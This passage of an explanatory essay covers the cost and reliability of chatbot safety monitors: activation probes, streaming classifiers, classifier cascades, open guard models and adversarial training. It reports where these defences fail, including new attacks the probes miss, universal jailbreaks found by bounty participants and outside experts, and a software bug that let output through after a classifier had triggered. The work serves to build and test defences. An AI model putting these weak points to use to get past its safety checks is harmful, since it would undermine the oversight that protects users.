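| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.42% | 0.2% | 10.64% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.74% | 2.04% |

The probes failed much as they did in the toy case. The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, and the attention probe missed most. MultiMax caught almost all of them but flagged many harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82 percent of those prompts. The team selected the rolling-mean attention probe for further work. Scoring the same design with MultiMax gave a lower but much more uncertain error.

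Training an attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate from 87.88 to 1.34 percent, so the original probe lacked suitable training data rather than capacity. But this training cost 22 times as much. A single million-token prompt would produce about 16 GB of activations at one layer of the hypothetical model. Kramár and colleagues could not fit their long-prompt activations into accelerator memory, so they built a system to move them in and out during training. The selected probe reached a similar error when trained only on short prompts, which made it much easier to retrain and experiment with.

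The paper states that the rolling probe scored with MultiMax outperforms every language model it was compared with, but the results table gives the probe an error of 2.50 percent, against 2.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table is more reliable than the text. The claim may date from an earlier draft, in which missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5. Under that weighting, the selected probe did have a lower error, at 0.88 percent against 0.94 for Pro and 1.32 for Flash. Kramár and colleagues abandoned the earlier weighting because it favoured thresholds that let too many attacks through.

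Even so, coming this close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost is a strong result. The selected probe's main weakness was newly generated attacks. It missed 42 percent of them, while Flash missed 21 percent. It also flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts, which would give the hypothetical service about 14,000 false alarms a day. That is too many for the service to block every flagged prompt automatically, so it makes sense to pass doubtful cases to a larger classifier.

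Every practical method missed at least 1 percent of the known jailbreaks, all of which came from publicly available jailbreaking techniques. One probe missed only 0.8 percent, but it flagged 44 percent of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues suspect that mislabelled examples account for some of the errors, and they don't claim that their methods do much against attackers who adapt to the defence. Google nevertheless used the findings to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini.

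The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at variants of MultiMax on its own. The final probe had a weighted error of 2.53 percent, about the same as the best hand-designed probes. The long-prompt test was slightly easier for this probe, though, because the search had used some long prompts to compare designs.

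### A hundred seeds for each design

Like other trained tools, probes vary with the training seed. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on the validation data, which they also used to set thresholds. These are the weighted errors on the test data:

| Design | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
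| Linear probe, mean | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Attention probe | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| MultiMax | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Rolling-mean attention probe | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Across all the designs, choosing a seed this way reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points on average, and by 0.3 for the median design. Replacing the mean linear probe with the rolling one reduced the error by 3.7 points at the median seed. A team with limited time should therefore work on the design first. Choosing among the best designs matters much less, since the differences between them were not statistically significant.

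The linear probe may be better than it looks here. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81 on a set of public classification tasks, while an ordinary logistic regression, which is also linear, reached 0.94. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) They attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. Better settings would probably narrow the gap on short prompts, but they wouldn't stop a long text from diluting the mean.

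The last column is optimistic because it uses the test data to pick the best seed, but it shows that some seeds were much better than the ones the team chose. The validation data contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so they could not show which seeds would work well on long inputs. With a more varied validation set, the team might have found better probes without changing the training.

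Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk, after which training 100 probes takes little computation. Anthropic's engineers instead recommend recomputing activations during training, because their probes read every layer. For the hypothetical model, that means 80 times as much data per token, and moving that much data takes longer than running the model again.

### Judging an answer as it streams

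The Gemini study covers only prompts, which are complete when the probe runs. To stop a harmful answer partway through, a probe has to evaluate each token before the model generates the rest. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains probes of this kind to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so harmless parts of an exchange can be labelled harmful. If two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one turns harmful later, the shared opening counts as harmful in one training example and harmless in the other. An ordinary loss that weights all tokens equally would push the probe towards a 50 percent probability of harm throughout the opening.

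Anthropic made two changes to the training. One is to average each token's score z with those of the 15 tokens before it:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

A single token at 10 among fifteen at −2 gives an average of −1.25, which still counts as harmless. A harmful passage that scores 3 on every token keeps its score of 3. The other change is to give more weight in the loss to the positions that look most harmful:

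loss = Σₜ wₜ × error(label, z̄ₜ), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here "error" is the usual cross-entropy penalty for a wrong probability, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Anthropic used τ = 1. If the opening of the harmful exchange scores −4 and the later part scores 3, each later position gets e⁷, or about 1,100, times the weight of an early one, so the probe is barely penalised for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on any position that looks harmful. This suits a live service, where a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

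In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a running one:

new average = α × new score + (1 − α) × old average

where α is a fixed fraction. This is convenient because the server has to remember only one number per conversation instead of 16 recent scores.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, whose work was not in the training data. They set the threshold so the probe would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded against a probe that read all the layers. That probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, as did probes trained without the smoothing or the weighting. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests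 than the separate classifiers did.

The team truncated the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so how well the probe works on longer inputs remains an open question. The results also come from a fixed set of attacks rather than from attackers adapting to the probe.

Smoothing matters because streaming probes that use a plain maximum tend to react to isolated keywords. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by requiring several passages to support a harmful verdict. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it reports a 35.55 percent improvement over strong streaming baselines in the share of harmful cases detected.

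A detector's speed also matters, because the user has already seen whatever came before the alarm. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) tested ToRA, a detector that reuses the protected model's computation, on 813 unsafe answers. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, ToRA caught 83.6 percent of them, with a median delay of five tokens. A separate guard model caught 84.7 percent with a delay of seven. A third detector, SingProbe, caught 71.8 percent but beat the other two on a different benchmark. A company would need to compare detectors on its own traffic before choosing one.

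### Tests on unfamiliar data

Published accuracy figures for probes often come from test prompts drawn from the same datasets as the training prompts, which makes the task too easy. In the collection that *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses to test detectors of malicious prompts, 11 of the 17 datasets are either entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A detector can score well on these by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. A stricter method is to leave one whole dataset out of training and test the detector on it.

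David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, ran this test on five types of probe, including attention and MultiMax, with 29 datasets and Llama 3.1 8B. On familiar datasets, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.998 and accuracy was above 99 percent. When they left a dataset out of training, AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 and accuracy to between 77 and 81 percent, depending on the probe. At 80 percent accuracy, the hypothetical service would get about 400,000 wrong verdicts a day. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

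A probe can be useless on data that differs too much from its training data. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) trained probes on datasets about rule violations in fields such as finance and law, then tested them on general safety datasets. The average AUC was 0.552, barely better than guessing. When probes were trained on the safety datasets and tested on the rule-violation datasets, the average was 0.476. On finance it was 0.294, so the probe usually scored violations lower than acceptable text.

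Probes can fail this way because they learn whatever separates the training examples most easily. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined a probe meant to detect whether a model takes its prompt to be a test or real use. All the tests in the probe's training data looked like benchmark questions. The probe misclassified more than 94 percent of realistic requests written in the same format. Training the same probe design on pairs that separated format from purpose fixed the problem.

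Reading more layers also seems to help. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) tested probes on nine models, leaving out one safety benchmark at a time. A linear probe on several layers had an average AUC of 0.889, compared with 0.842 for the best single-layer probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes each activation in relation to a set of reference examples. For probes trained on one set of maths problems and tested on another, this raised AUC from 0.630 to 0.753. That is a large gain, but 0.753 is still too low for a filter that has to keep false alarms rare.

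Some shifts in the input do little harm to probes. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model had mixed up details in its prompt, then changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting information. On all six models, the probe still predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did. But each change altered one feature of an artificial task, while a new type of attack can alter many at once.

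### Updates and rounding errors

Updating a model can degrade its probes even when the data stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models without retraining the probes. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 1 to 3 percent of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43 to 54 percent of cases, and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable. Probes for personal information degraded most, while those that distinguish unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes held up well.

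Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information the probes detect rather than erased it. Realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 damaged probes that Duan tried it on, without new labels. This is encouraging for a company that updates its chatbot often, although both models are far smaller than the hypothetical one. The company still has to test its probes after each update to find out which need repair.

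Even an unchanged model doesn't produce exactly the same activations each time, because the serving engine's batch size varies and affects how the GPU rounds its sums. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, compared probe verdicts across batch sizes and numerical precisions on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the probe read the prompt, only 0.076 percent of verdicts changed. At that rate, about 1,500 of the hypothetical service's two million daily requests would get a different verdict on a second run, mostly in cases very close to the threshold.

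During generation, up to 2.8 percent of verdicts changed, mainly because rounding had led the model to choose a different word. Verdicts differed 12.9 percent of the time when the two runs were on different text, and at most 0.15 percent of the time when the text was the same. If a user appeals against a blocked answer, the company should therefore check the original saved text, because running the prompt again may produce a different answer and verdict.

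## Screening traffic with classifiers in stages

A probe can screen every request with almost no computation, but even good probes flag too many harmless requests to be used for blocking people automatically. A separate classifier, usually a language model trained or prompted to judge whether a conversation is harmful, can handle unfamiliar attacks better but needs far more computation. A cascade screens all the traffic with the probe and passes only suspicious or uncertain cases to the separate classifier.

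### The price of a second model

Unlike a probe, a separate classifier needs its own forward pass. If it reads every token once, its overhead is roughly its parameter count divided by the chatbot's. An 8-billion-parameter classifier would add about 11 percent to the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter service. Kramár and colleagues point out that a classifier as capable as the chatbot could double the cost of the service.

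In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers from models of five sizes and found that smaller ones consistently caught fewer attacks at the same false positive rate.

A classifier that reread the whole conversation after each of the 100 tokens in an average answer would process about 45,000 tokens for a 500-token request. Anthropic's classifiers cache their earlier computations, so they process each token only once.

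Some classifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes even more computation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that such reasoning used up to 16 percent of total compute in some launches. If the other 84 percent went to serving the model, the reasoning added 19 percent to the compute used for serving.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

The average cost of screening a request is

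cost = c₁ + p × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and p is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. If requests differ a lot in length, p should be the share of tokens rather than of requests.

In a cascade that Anthropic built from two language models, the first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10 percent of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the total is 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433, so running the second stage on everything would take 2.3 times as much compute. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of the cascade's total, which limits how much escalating less traffic can save. Even if the first stage escalated nothing, the total would still be 0.333.

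A first stage that uses less compute reduces the total far more. A probe's c₁ is close to zero, and Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5 percent of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure.

Escalation also makes false alarms less harmful. On the hypothetical service, a first stage that flags 10 percent of traffic would catch 200,000 requests a day. Refusing them all would ruin the product, but sending them to a second classifier only takes some computation and perhaps a short delay.

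### Anthropic's successive systems

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a constitution, a set of written rules about which content is allowed. A language model uses the rules to write harmful and harmless examples, which Anthropic uses to train the classifiers. The 2025 system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier scored every token and could stop the answer partway.

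The version that Anthropic considered practical used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues estimated its overhead at 23.7 percent, based on the cost per token for a sample of real queries and assuming efficient caching. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

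These figures apply to a narrow set of rules about chemical weapons. With the broader rules, which also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. The much-cited human testing used another version, an early prototype. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417) and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic, so this is weak evidence about any system a company could deploy. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation, presumably in a later round.

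An answer can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced their separate prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier that reads both together. They needed no new training technique, because the existing prompt classifier already did the job well. The exchange classifier used about 50 percent more compute than the two separate classifiers, because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers as well as the prompts, whereas a smaller model had read the answers before.

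The two-stage cascade then cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Much of this reduction came from the newer second-stage classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which by itself used a third of the compute of the old exchange classifier. That leaves a factor of only 1.8 for staging. The formula gives 2.3, but the published inputs are approximate.

The latest version uses a linear probe as its first stage. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

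final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.2, so a strongly positive probe score can outweigh a mildly negative classifier score. This system uses over 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about eight times less than the two-stage cascade, as the formula predicts.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
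|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

If the first row corresponds to the 2025 overhead of 23.7 percent, the last row corresponds to 0.8 percent. Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 percent fits this, but it is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, while the system ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus models are larger and more expensive to run, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to their cost. The overhead on Sonnet was probably higher than 1 percent.

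### Refusals on live traffic

Anthropic tested the latest version for a month in shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. This version flagged 0.05 percent of requests. On the hypothetical service, that would be 1,000 flagged requests a day, compared with 7,600 at the 2025 rate of 0.38 percent.

Anthropic describes this as an 87 percent drop, which is correct but flattering, because the older design refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison. Against that rate, the drop is about 32 percent, and both the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade refused less traffic than the latest version does. The systems guarded different models at different times, so I wouldn't read much into gaps of a few hundredths of a percentage point, but the large drop in refusals seems to have come before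 the probes.

A rate of 0.05 percent makes alarms more useful because a larger share of them are correct. If the system catches 180 of the service's 200 harmful requests a day, 18 percent of its 1,000 flags are correct, compared with about 2 percent for the earlier detector, which had a 0.4 percent false positive rate.

### How hard the systems are to break

Anthropic tested each system by paying red-teamers to attack it. The largest rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

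The rates in the table fall with each new system, but the vulnerability counts are small. If the latest version were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, a test of 198,000 queries would still find at most one vulnerability about half the time. The exchange classifier's improvement on the older design could also be due to chance, since a test of the same size at the older design's rate would find two or fewer vulnerabilities about one time in five. Pooling the three newer systems gives firmer evidence of improvement, with eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate.

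The time attackers needed did not rise consistently across the designs. Four attacks on the older design answered all the questions, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. For the two-stage cascade, the average high-risk vulnerability took 33 hours to find. The only one found in the latest version took 30 hours, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum time for any system. But a system with 13 discoveries is more likely to have a quick one among them than a system with only one discovery.

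Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the marking schemes, and paid more for attacks that worked on every question. The samples and higher pay should have helped attackers, so the later systems may have faced a harder test, unless the new questions were harder to get answered.

No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Their success matters more than the difference between 0.0088 and 0.0051. The bounty results show what motivated outsiders can do in tens of hours, and a determined team with its own software can do more. No universal jailbreak was found for the final system either, but that result comes from the same kind of bounty programme that failed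 to find one for the cascade.

Errors in the surrounding software can also defeat a good classifier. During the 2025 tests, one apparently universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered. Companies need to test attacks on the whole deployed system, because testing the classifier alone would miss such an error.

### Google's cascade

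Anthropic's probe can only escalate. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested on requests for help with cyberattacks, the probe can also decide by itself. It uses two thresholds:

- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the request passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags it.
- In between, a prompted language model decides.

When the cascade deferred about 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues put its cost at roughly one fiftieth of Flash's. If all prompts were equally long, deferring 8 percent of them would cost about one twelfth as much as using Flash for everything. Prompt length may explain the difference, because the test prompts ranged from a few words to about a million tokens, and deferring mostly short ones would make the cascade far cheaper. A service with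 prompts of more uniform length should expect a smaller saving.

It may seem odd that a cascade can beat its better half. It can do so when the two parts make different mistakes and the probe's score indicates which part to trust. Here is an invented example with 10,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks:

| Probe's score | Requests | Probe alone | Language model alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
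| Low | 9,150 harmless, 4 attacks | 0 false alarms, 4 missed | 27 false alarms, 2 missed | 0 false alarms, 4 missed |
| Middle | 745 harmless, 51 attacks | 60 false alarms, 16 missed | 15 false alarms, 8 missed | 15 false alarms, 8 missed |
| High | 5 harmless, 45 attacks | 5 false alarms, 0 missed | 2 false alarms, 5 missed | 5 false alarms, 0 missed |
| Total | 9,900 harmless, 100 attacks | 65 false alarms, 20 missed | 44 false alarms, 15 missed | 20 false alarms, 12 missed |

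The language model is better than the probe overall, but it occasionally misjudges one of the thousands of cases that are easy for the probe. Deferring more cases to the language model would bring some of these mistakes back. Kramár and colleagues also found that the error rose again once the cascade deferred more than the best share of cases.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Most of the error bars overlap, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into the order of the methods. They also drew the cost curves by plotting test-data results for many thresholds, which could make the best points look slightly better than they are. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

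Anthropic's experiments gave similar results. The scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, so averaging the probe's and classifier's scores cancelled more errors. On stored attacks, a cascade of probe and classifier was more robust than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. The production system saves less because it escalates 5.5 percent of traffic, which limits the saving to a factor of about 18.

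### Attacks that the first stage misses

In the invented example, the cascade lets through two low-scoring attacks that the language model would have caught. More generally, if the first stage can't flag anything by itself,

attacks caught = share escalated × share of those that the second stage flags

If the first stage flags 95 percent of attacks and the second stage catches 95 percent of those, the cascade catches about 90 percent of attacks. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 95 percent. An attacker who finds a kind of attack that the first stage misses also bypasses the second, and the operator may not notice because nothing else checks the conversation.

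The usual remedy is to escalate more traffic to the next stage. Anthropic set the first-stage threshold of its two-stage cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal collections. This protects against familiar attacks, but a new kind may score lower. Google's probe alone missed 42 percent of newly generated attacks, as the previous section described. A cascade escalates only the attacks that the probe is uncertain about, so it still misses those that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

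The compute added by escalating more traffic as a precaution depends on the first stage. In the cascade of two language models, escalating 20 percent instead of 10 raises the total compute from 0.433 to 0.533, or by 23 percent. With a probe as the first stage, doubling the escalated share doubles the compute, but an overhead of about 1 percent would only rise to 2 percent. That seems reasonable where a missed attack could be very serious.

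In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small classifiers, tuned to miss very little, to check only whether content is about the topic. A reasoning model then judges whether the content they flag is acceptable. The first task is easier, and the small classifiers should be harder to mislead because they don't have to recognise bad intentions. But they also escalate ordinary homework questions about cells, so a service with many biology students would save much less by screening in stages.

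### Open guard models

A company without Anthropic's resources can start with an open-weight guard model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, applies the constitutional method to models with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. Training the smaller one on 1.2 million examples took eight hours on two H100 GPUs. Both models read only prompts, so they can't stop a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

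Its developers compared it with other open guards, including Meta's Llama Guard 4, Google's ShieldGemma and Nvidia's NemoGuard, on seven benchmarks. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught. The ToxicChat benchmark consists of real questions to a chatbot. The last column shows the overhead if the model screens every prompt on the hypothetical service.

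| Guard model | Parameters | Average F1 | ToxicChat F1 | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 billion | 90.9 | 83.5 | 0.9% |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4 billion | 92.1 | 84.5 | 4.6% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.0 | 71.5 | 8.0% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 85.8 | 70.8 | 8.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 86.2 | 68.9 | 9.1% |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 82.9 | 75.6 | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | 51.3 | 13.7% |
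| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 70.0 | 72.9 | 30.9% |

OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-safeguard, reasons from a written policy that the operator supplies, so changing the rules takes no retraining. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* lists ToxicChat scores of 79.3 and 79.9 for the model's two sizes, which shows that a larger model isn't always much better, although OpenAI produced these figures itself, using its own prompt. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better.

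The smaller HaloGuard flags 4.3 percent of harmless benchmark prompts and misses 9.5 percent of harmful ones. If it flagged the same share of harmless requests in production, the hypothetical service would refuse about 86,000 of them a day. The true number would probably be lower, since benchmarks contain many borderline prompts. The comparison with Anthropic's 0.05 percent is also unfair because HaloGuard covers many more kinds of harm. The developers reviewed a sample of the errors and concluded that 77 percent of the apparent misses were mislabeled harmless prompts. That may be largely right, but they used their own constitution to judge.

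*HaloGuard 1.0* suggests running the smaller model on all traffic and the larger one on borderline cases. If 10 percent of traffic were escalated, the overhead on the hypothetical service would be about 1.4 percent. It is unclear whether the second check would catch more attacks, because the paper gives two sets of error rates for the larger model. The larger model misses 7.7 percent of harmful prompts in one set and 9.6 percent in the other, and the second figure is slightly higher than the smaller model's.

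A bigger problem is that the smaller model flags 68.5 percent of harmless prompts in Hindi, Tamil and other Indic languages. If it escalated all of these, the cascade would use nearly 90 percent as much compute as running the larger model on everything. The larger model wouldn't clear most of these prompts either, since it flags 60.7 percent of harmless prompts in the same languages.

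## Adversarial training and the cost of robustness

A cascade leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, so an attack that gets past the classifiers reaches a model that is as easy to fool as before. Adversarial training changes the model by training it on adversarial examples, which are inputs a program has altered to make the model fail, until it handles them correctly. Serving the finished model still takes one forward pass per input, but training can take many times as much compute, and at least for image classifiers, the model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

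Researchers developed adversarial training on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing each pixel slightly. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, a classifier trained in the ordinary way correctly labels 94.78 percent of clean test images, but 0.00 percent under attack.

### One training step

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest loss under the worst allowed change to each input:

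min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], where |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the change to the image, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization.

No formula gives the worst δ for a large network, so the program approaches it in steps, using projected gradient descent (PGD):

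δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∂L/∂δ))

Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and "clip" brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses α = 2 and ε = 8, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. For example, a pixel with a brightness of 100 and a random starting change of +3 starts at 103. If brightening it raises the loss, the first step takes it to 105 and the second to 107. The third would take it to 109, so the program clips it to 108. After ten such steps, the program runs an ordinary training step on the altered image.

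*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) roughly estimates adversarial training time as ordinary training time multiplied by the number of attack steps. With the training step itself included, training with ten attack steps takes about eleven times as much compute as ordinary training. This estimate is somewhat too high because the attack needs gradients only for the image, so each attack step takes as much compute as two forward passes instead of three. The total is then 20 + 3 = 23 forward passes, or about 7.7 times the usual 3. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27, or nine times, because their loss also compares the model's outputs on the clean and altered images.

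### Cheaper attacks and sudden collapse

The first attempts at adversarial training on ImageNet used weaker attacks to save compute. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained mostly against single-step attacks, and the model became robust only to those. Some of their models scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones, because the attack uses the correct label to calculate its changes and the models had learned to infer the label from the pattern of those changes. Two years later, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* applied multi-step PGD to ImageNet by spreading the work over 53 machines.

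"Free" adversarial training, from 2019, computes the attack during the backward pass that training already does. That pass can produce gradients for both the weights and the image, so the program updates both at once. It repeats this several times on the same batch so that the changes to the image build up, and makes correspondingly fewer passes over the dataset, which keeps the total compute close to that of ordinary training. "Fast" adversarial training takes a single attack step from a random starting point. For each image, this adds the compute of 2 forward passes to the 3 that ordinary training uses, for a total of 5, or 1.7 times the usual amount.

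Both can fail abruptly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. A single-step attack tests the model at only one point, usually with most pixels changed by the maximum allowed amount. The model can learn to classify that point correctly but still misclassify the same image when each pixel is changed by half as much. Its accuracy then stays high against the training attack but falls to nearly zero against a multi-step attack.

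*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows how strongly this depends on the size of the allowed change. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, free training gave 40.23 percent robust accuracy with a limit of 8, 28.04 percent with 12, and 0.00 percent with 16. The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. N-FGSM is a single-step method with extra random noise, and N-AAER adds a penalty meant to prevent the collapse.

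| Largest change to a pixel | N-FGSM | N-AAER | PGD, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.68% | 22.93% | 23.78% |
| 16 | 10.30% | 10.35% | 10.93% |
| 32 | 0.00% | 3.46% | 4.13% |

At the usual perturbation limit of 8, training with one attack step comes within about a point of training with ten, so the savings in computation are real. But a team that uses a single-step method should test the model against a multi-step attack throughout training. A ten-step test on 1,000 images takes only about 21,000 forward passes.

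### What more compute buys

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, asked whether a larger training run could solve the problem on CIFAR-10. They trained classifiers with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. With good synthetic images, the best use of extra compute is to increase N and D at about the same rate.

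Using these results, they trained a model that reached 73.71 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, up from the previous record of 71.07 percent. They also showed that earlier teams' models were too large for the compute used to train them. A model less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained with the same compute, scored about one percentage point higher. This matters more to a company than the record, because a smaller model uses less compute on every image.

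Bartoldson and colleagues predict that, with further scaling, robust accuracy at sorting tiny images into ten classes will level off near 90 percent, roughly their estimate of human performance. They estimate that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which would occupy 25,000 data-centre GPUs for about 3,000 years. By the 6N rule, that is about 160,000 times the compute needed to train the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter chatbot on 15 trillion tokens. The estimate extrapolates almost a billionfold beyond their largest run, so the exact figure is unreliable, but even a thousandth of that compute would be out of reach.

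Part of the remaining error comes from invalid test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because the image no longer clearly matched its label. In some, the attack had turned the object into a recognisable example of another class. Removing the invalid images raised the model's score from 73.71 to 79.49 percent and the estimated human score from 90.46 to 96.46 percent. The panel of three colleagues was small, but the gap between model and human barely changed, so invalid images don't explain why the model is behind.

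Robustness on ImageNet had more room to improve. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a one-billion-parameter model on more than a billion images from the web. Its robust accuracy was 71.0 percent, up from a previous best of 59.6 percent, and it labelled 83.9 percent of clean images correctly. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 4, instead of 8 for CIFAR-10, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

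The run took about 12 times as much compute as the previous best. Without two economies, it would have taken about 250 times as much. Wang and colleagues did most of the training on small images with weak attacks, then finished with a short stage at full size with three attack steps. They tested each economy on a smaller model:

- Halving the width and height of the images in the first stage cut the compute by three quarters and robust accuracy by 2.0 points.
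- Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage halved its compute and left robust accuracy unchanged at 52.5 percent.
- Leaving out the final stage reduced robust accuracy from 52.5 to 39.3 percent.

Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation as they scaled up, but the returns were already shrinking. Their largest model used 60 percent more compute than their second largest and gained 1.2 points. Increasing model size helped little without more data. Going from their middle size to the next one up added 0.2 points on ImageNet alone and 2.2 points on a dataset ten times as large.

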